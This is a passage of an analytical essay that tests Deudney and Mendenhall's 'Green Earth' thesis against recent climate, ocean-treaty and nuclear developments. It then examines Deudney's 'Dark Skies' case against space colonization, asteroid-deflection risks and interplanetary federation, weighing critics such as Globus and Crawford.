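The American order promotes nuclear energy, alongside domestic fossil fuels, as a way to free the country from dependence on rivals and to power industries such as artificial intelligence. Climate change is not its reason, though the 2023 pledge does appeal to it. People can therefore support the same reactor without sharing a view of humanity's place on Earth, and the revival of nuclear power is mostly a case of separate interests coinciding. The revival would support the thesis better if large numbers of the environmentalists who once fought reactors had changed their minds, as Stewart Brand did.

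**The High Seas Treaty** gives Deudney and Mendenhall's argument the strongest support of the four cases. It covers the ocean beyond any country's jurisdiction, which is nearly two thirds of the sea's surface. It lets its members create protected areas there, requires them to assess the environmental effects of new activities, and provides for sharing the benefits of genetic material from marine organisms.

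Governments have joined the High Seas Treaty quickly. According to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, the treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023, reached the sixty ratifications it needed on 19 September 2025, and entered into force on 17 January 2026. The first sixty ratifications took two years, and some forty more followed in the next year. The Alliance, which campaigns for the treaty, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Papua New Guinea, Zimbabwe and Brunei as the latest to join in September 2026 in *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Nigeria deposited its ratification in November, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026), in time for the members' first conference in January 2027.

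Zimbabwe has accepted duties towards the deep ocean even though it has no coast, which is some evidence of a shared belief that the ocean is everyone's concern. It also has an interest in doing so, since poorer countries stand to gain from sharing the benefits from marine genetic resources.

Ratifying has also required little of governments so far. The treaty leaves fishing to the regional bodies that already manage it and seabed mining to a separate authority. Its members can create a protected area by a three-quarters vote if they cannot agree unanimously, but a government that objects can opt out on certain grounds. The case for a shared civilization will be much stronger if countries with large distant-water fleets accept a closed area that reduces their catch.

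The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. That same month, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement is based. Marien had feared something like this when he reviewed *New Earth Politics* just after the 2016 election, and criticized environmentalists for not being realistic enough about politics. Beliefs that a whole society takes for granted do not usually change with an election, but in American politics care for the climate is still one party's position. Even so, the country's fossil emissions are expected to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, mainly because coal use is falling after a spike caused by a cold year and expensive gas.

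The remaining members also agreed on little. Their conference in Antalya in November 2026 was the longest in the history of the talks and ended without adopting its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the "Antalya pact", which had no clear wording on curbing fossil fuels. Members also did not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for helping countries adapt.

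Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame Europe. Writing for the Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries, they say that many of these countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on money, and that the EU threatened to walk out over the fossil-fuel wording. They also list the EU's carbon tax on imports among the grievances. The two accounts differ about who was unreasonable, but in both, governments bargain over who must give up what, as separate interests do, even if most of them accept that the climate is a common problem.

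Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries endorsed a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy use from electricity by 2035. They may have acted partly out of concern for the planet, but a country that imports its oil and can generate its own power would also save money by switching to electricity. The war in Iran had just shown again how expensive imported oil can be.

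## Deudney's case against space expansion and its links to the chapter

Early in 2016, the year "Green Earth" came out, Deudney was also writing a book about what people should not do. His *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that settling space would make human extinction more likely. Mendenhall had no part in writing it, so its views on space should not be attributed to her.

Deudney argues against "space expansionism", the belief that humanity should greatly enlarge its activities in space and settle there. He sorts space programs into three groups, each named after its best-known advocates: military control of space (the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun), colonies and asteroid mining (the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky), and arms control, science and the protection of the Earth (the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan). According to The New Atlantis, Deudney favours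 something very close to the Clarke–Sagan program.

### Missiles as space weapons

Deudney thinks histories of the Space Age, which usually run from Sputnik to the Moon landings and beyond, leave out its largest program, the ballistic missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile climbs out of the atmosphere, coasts through space, where no air slows it, and comes down on another continent in under half an hour. Boston Review's *Dark Skies* quotes him calling it "the quintessential space weapon". A bomber takes hours to cover the same distance, and its government can call it back. Deudney therefore concludes that the main effect of the Space Age so far has been to make nuclear war more likely. By the same reasoning, he counts nuclear arms control as the most successful space program.

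Al Globus, an advocate of space settlement, objects in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that this is a little like blaming the car industry for tanks. The American space program stopped relying on missiles after its first launchers, and most of the space economy is now commercial. It was worth $383.5 billion worldwide in 2017, when NASA's budget was about $19.6 billion.

Globus is right that cancelling a Mars colony would not remove any warheads. Deudney's classification matters more narrowly, because it changes the track record of space activity. If missiles count as a use of space, the first large use made humanity less safe, and people who expect the next one to turn out better need to explain why. But Perkovich (2022), in *An Inflection Point for Space*, points out that nuclear deterrence may also have reduced conflict among the major powers, and we cannot know how the Cold War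 would have gone without missiles.

### How to aim an asteroid

Defence against asteroids is Deudney's best example of a benefit that carries a danger. The Earth orbits at about 30 kilometres per second, so it travels its own diameter in about seven minutes. An asteroid on a collision course will therefore miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late. Engineers could change its arrival time this much with a very small push years in advance, because the change in position builds up over time. Ten years ahead, a change in speed of about one centimetre per second is enough. NASA tested the method in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

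A push as small as the one needed to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also turn a near miss into a collision. Anyone who can protect the Earth from asteroids could, with better aim, use one to attack it.

The defence makes people safer only if it removes more risk than it creates. Asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Even a perfect defence against them would leave people worse off if it created a chance greater than 1 in 5,000 per century that somebody would aim such an asteroid at the Earth. The natural risk for the coming century is lower still, because astronomers have already found most asteroids of this size and none is known to be on course to hit. Crawford (2022), in his review of *Dark Skies*, disagrees with much of the book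 but accepts this point. He thinks that, if anarchy spreads between worlds, a deliberate strike in the next few centuries is almost certainly more likely than a natural one.

Globus replies that asteroids make poor weapons. Almost any push will make an asteroid miss the Earth, but making one hit requires exact knowledge of its composition and of forces as slight as the pressure of sunlight. A suitable asteroid might not pass by for hundreds of years. An attacker would often have to start years or decades before the impact, and astronomers would probably notice the new course in time to correct it. A nuclear warhead is smaller, easier to steer and much easier to hide.

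This argument is convincing about a government that wants to win a war on Earth, but less so about one that wants to destroy the Earth and can wait. A government on Mars could survive the result. Globus concedes that aiming would become practical if miners routinely moved asteroids, though he expects them to process the rock where it is. He also concedes that a spy in the tracking organization might conceal a change of course, and suggests several independent tracking systems as a safeguard. An asteroid attack is therefore hardly a danger today, but it would become one if other parts of space expansion succeeded.

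Deudney still wants asteroid defence, but he would forbid any single state or company to develop the technology for moving asteroids, and have the spacefaring states build it together. Sagan wanted to wait for a world government before developing it. The New Atlantis prefers Deudney's arrangement because the members of a consortium would slow each other down, but warns that the consortium could also abuse its monopoly.

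### Colonies and the world state

Colonies could supply a motive for such an attack. Deudney expects settlers to grow apart from people on Earth, first in politics and culture and eventually, with the help of genetic engineering, in biology. The result would be a "solar archipelago" of armed worlds, a new case of the anarchy he described in *Bounding Power*. Earth would be at a disadvantage because its gravity makes weapons expensive to launch from the surface and easy to drop onto it. Deudney compares a first colony on Mars to the first cancer cell in a body, which is dangerous because of what it will grow into.

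The Earth would then have an outside enemy, which it now lacks, and its people would have a reason to unite under a heavily armed government. In the 2016 interview, Deudney describes two other routes to an authoritarian world state. A country that stationed enough weapons in orbit could dominate everyone below. A giant structure in orbit, even one with a peaceful purpose such as supplying energy, would give whoever controlled it a weapon that could reach the whole planet.

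Globus doubts that outside threats produce tyranny, because North and South Korea faced similar circumstances and ended up with opposite systems. But South Korea was itself under authoritarian rule for most of the period before 1987, which weakens the example.

The book's list of threats also includes new species hostile to humans, unforeseeable dangers, and a weakening of the treaties that restrain dangerous technologies. Deudney argues that rival worlds would find it harder to control artificial superintelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. A reviewer in Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020) answers that people will modify their bodies on Earth whether or not anyone settles space. Globus thinks remote settlements would be good places for risky research, because thousands of kilometres of vacuum would contain an accident. But the same distance would make it harder for inspectors to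 monitor the research.

### What Deudney would give up and what he would keep

Deudney's remedy is to reverse, regulate and relinquish. By relinquishing he means "completely forgoing a technology or activity". Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, observes that relinquishing does most of the work. The main proposals are:

- **Give up:** nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, orbiting weapons for attacking satellites, colonies on Mars and the asteroids, and very large structures in Earth orbit.
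- **Allow only as a joint project:** the technology for changing asteroids' orbits.
- **Keep or expand:** satellites that monitor the environment and arms agreements, robotic exploration of the solar system, and shared research on the International Space Station.

Deudney would also strengthen the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit and prevents states from claiming the Moon. He wants the ban on colonies to last "at least several centuries". He accepts that humanity must leave the Earth in the very long run, but the Sun will keep the planet habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves time to prepare. For now he thinks people should "stay home" and put the planet in better order.

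Other critics of space settlement are stricter than Deudney. The philosopher Ben Bramble argues in a 2026 book, *Lunacy*, that all new space activities in the short to medium term should be scientific and run by governments. Foust (2026), in his review of *Lunacy*, considers this as unrealistic as a million-person city on Mars in 25 years, and says it would probably rule out communications and navigation satellites. Deudney has no objection to useful satellites, since he judges a space project by its effects on the Earth.

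### Oasis Earth and "Green Earth"

Deudney calls the planet "Oasis Earth". According to New Books Network, he thinks the most important practical discovery of Space Age science is that people live on a small, fragile planet full of life, surrounded by trillions of miles of desolate wilderness. Unlike European settlers in America, who found air, water and soil when they arrived, settlers on Mars would have to manufacture their air.

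Deudney also places the Earth's boundary higher than most people do, counting the region where satellites orbit as the planet's outer shell. On his view, a rocket that enters orbit has moved from one part of the Earth to another, so an Earth-centered policy can include a good deal of activity in space.

Whether *Dark Skies* cites "Green Earth" is unconfirmed, and none of the reviewers discussed here mentions the chapter. Deudney was, however, working on the book in the year the chapter appeared. The links between the two arguments are inferred from published accounts of each.

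**Earth as home.** Mendenhall's abstract lists beliefs about humanity's place in the cosmos as part of green civilization, and "Oasis Earth" would fit well among them. In *Dark Skies*, Deudney also hopes that pictures of the Earth from space will encourage a "Whole Earth Identity", which resembles the earth religion he wrote about earlier. But the book sounds less hopeful than the chapter. The New Atlantis notes that Deudney seems to lament more than once that a "one earth" outlook has not developed as strongly as environmentalists hoped, while the chapter presented something very similar as already emerging. Both can be true if it is emerging slowly. The change in tone might reflect Mendenhall's influence on the chapter, the four years between the two works, or just their different purposes.

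**Distrust of large technological programs.** Mendenhall describes green civilization as a challenge to a "scientific-technological civilization". *Dark Skies* opens with a prologue on "machine civilization", according to NHBS's contents list. In the interview, Deudney called space expansion a cosmic extension of the "Promethean" project that began with Francis Bacon. He and Mendenhall are probably opposing much the same thing, though neither says so. Neither work rejects technology as such. The chapter called for a reassessment of nuclear power, and Deudney places himself between people who welcome every new machine and people who fear them all. He calls this position "Cautious Soterianism", after the Greek goddess of safety.

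Space expansionists have their own cosmological stories about human purpose. Tsiolkovsky called the Earth humanity's cradle and said that nobody can live in a cradle for ever. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, presents life on several planets as the next step in evolution, after the move from the oceans to land. Deudney objects that evolution does not make creatures kinder, and that isolated populations become separate species, which compete. He also reverses Tsiolkovsky's image, saying that growing up "means putting aside the fairy tales of childhood" (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*).

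If people need a story about where they are going, green civilization and space expansion are rival stories. This too is an inference, and it is awkward for the chapter. Deudney objects that the appeal of the space story keeps people from examining the consequences of expansion, and an appealing story about the dawn of a green civilization calls for the same care.

### Would people be safer without settlements?

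Globus mainly criticizes Deudney for never comparing a future with space settlements to one without them. He names five dangers to humanity if it lives only on Earth: a large asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, a pandemic and a technology that escapes control. Independent settlements might survive these and later help repopulate Earth.

The criticism of Deudney's method is fair, and so is Globus's complaint that Deudney's book doesn't quantify the threats it describes, though Globus gives no probabilities in his own comparison either. The weakness in Globus's case is its reliance on "independent" settlements. A settlement is a refuge only once it can survive without supplies from Earth, including spare parts for the machines that make its air. Until then it would fail soon after Earth's industries did, and rivalry over space might already be adding to the danger. Most of the disasters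 on Globus's list would leave Earth more habitable than Mars, so well-stocked shelters here would probably protect people sooner and more cheaply.

Deudney dismisses the death of the Sun as too distant to guide policy, but a war with Mars is also distant. The New Atlantis points out that English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and that Mars would be far harder to settle. People would have a long time to work out how to live with a colony before it became dangerous. Deudney answers in the interview that expansion will be very hard to stop once it starts. That seems doubtful while the colonists depend on supplies from Earth, though cutting them off would mean bringing them home or letting them die.

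### Planetary science and the politics of giving things up

Milligan argues that Deudney's focus on the Earth neglects what other planets can teach about it. Research on Mars's polar ice or Venus's atmosphere may help people cope with climate change, and he thinks a strong research program needs a lot of infrastructure in space. He overstates the history when he says scientists recognized the Earth's greenhouse effect because they had already found one on Venus. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in about 1860, and Svante Arrhenius calculated the resulting warming in 1896. Scientists did later learn from Venus how extreme the effect can become.

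Deudney wants more robotic science, and robots have done nearly all the planetary science so far. Lovelock's work on Mars, which led him to Gaia theory, did not require a colony either. Milligan may be right that a larger space economy would make research cheaper, but he would need to show that the extra knowledge was worth the extra danger.

His other, more damaging objection is that Deudney does not explain how governments would come to give anything up. The major powers have kept their nuclear weapons even though the danger has always been obvious. Law & Liberty adds that a great power might break an agreement for the prestige of founding the first Mars colony, and asks what the others would be willing to do about it.

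The best reply is that people find it easier to give up something that does not exist yet. In 1991 governments agreed to ban mining in Antarctica before any company had begun it. Mars is similar because nobody lives there and no industry depends on it. But resistance to giving it up is growing. Wismayer (2026), in *The Mars Delusion*, reports that SpaceX has cut the cost of reaching space to around $1,500 per kilogram, from over $54,000 in the space shuttle era. Deudney had compared cheaper launches to cheaper uranium enrichment. In 2016, he said, expansionists were hoping for a thousandfold fall in cost. That is still a long way off, but American and Chinese planners now talk of sending people to Mars in 2033.

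The opportunity for governments to forgo weapons in space has partly passed. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said publicly that the United States has weapons in orbit. According to Salter's *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (2026), a military statement described them as able to disrupt, degrade or even destroy an adversary's capabilities. Deudney wanted governments to forgo weapons similar to these. He does not appear to have commented on the announcement. His latest public discussion of the subject seems to be Novara Media's podcast *The New Space Race Is an Arms Race*, from November 2024.

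### A federation of worlds

Crawford accepts most of the dangers but proposes a different solution. He thinks a federal world government will probably be necessary to deal with problems on Earth, and that space colonies could join it from the start, before they became rivals. Federations can cover great distances, as the United States does by including Hawaii. Crawford also uses Deudney's own concept of "effective distance", which measures distance by how long communication takes. A radio message reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, while news in 1787 could take weeks to cross the thirteen American states, so by this measure the solar system is smaller than the United States was then.

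In the book, Deudney dismisses interplanetary federation as impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford finds this comparison forced. A better argument against federation is that it requires moving people as well as messages. Hawaii is a few hours from California by air, but people take six months or more to reach Mars, and a good opportunity to leave comes only about every 26 months, so a federal government would struggle to send help or enforce a ruling there.

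Crawford also argues that any world government would have to concentrate some power to deal with common threats, even if there were no space colonies. But Deudney prefers mutual restraints to a world state, and these can work without a central army only while the Earth has no outside enemy, which space colonies could become.

Much of the disagreement is about what should come first. Deudney wants people to bring nuclear weapons under control and stop wrecking the environment before they consider settling space. Crawford expects federation and settlement to develop together over the next century or so. He fears that people who wait for centuries may miss their chance, and he doubts that academic arguments will hold back the governments and companies that want to go. Crawford also argues that Deudney's hope for a Whole Earth Identity partly undermines the case for staying home, since space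 activity helps to create that identity. Deudney can accept this point without accepting colonies, because astronauts took the famous photographs of the whole Earth on missions that lasted less than two weeks.
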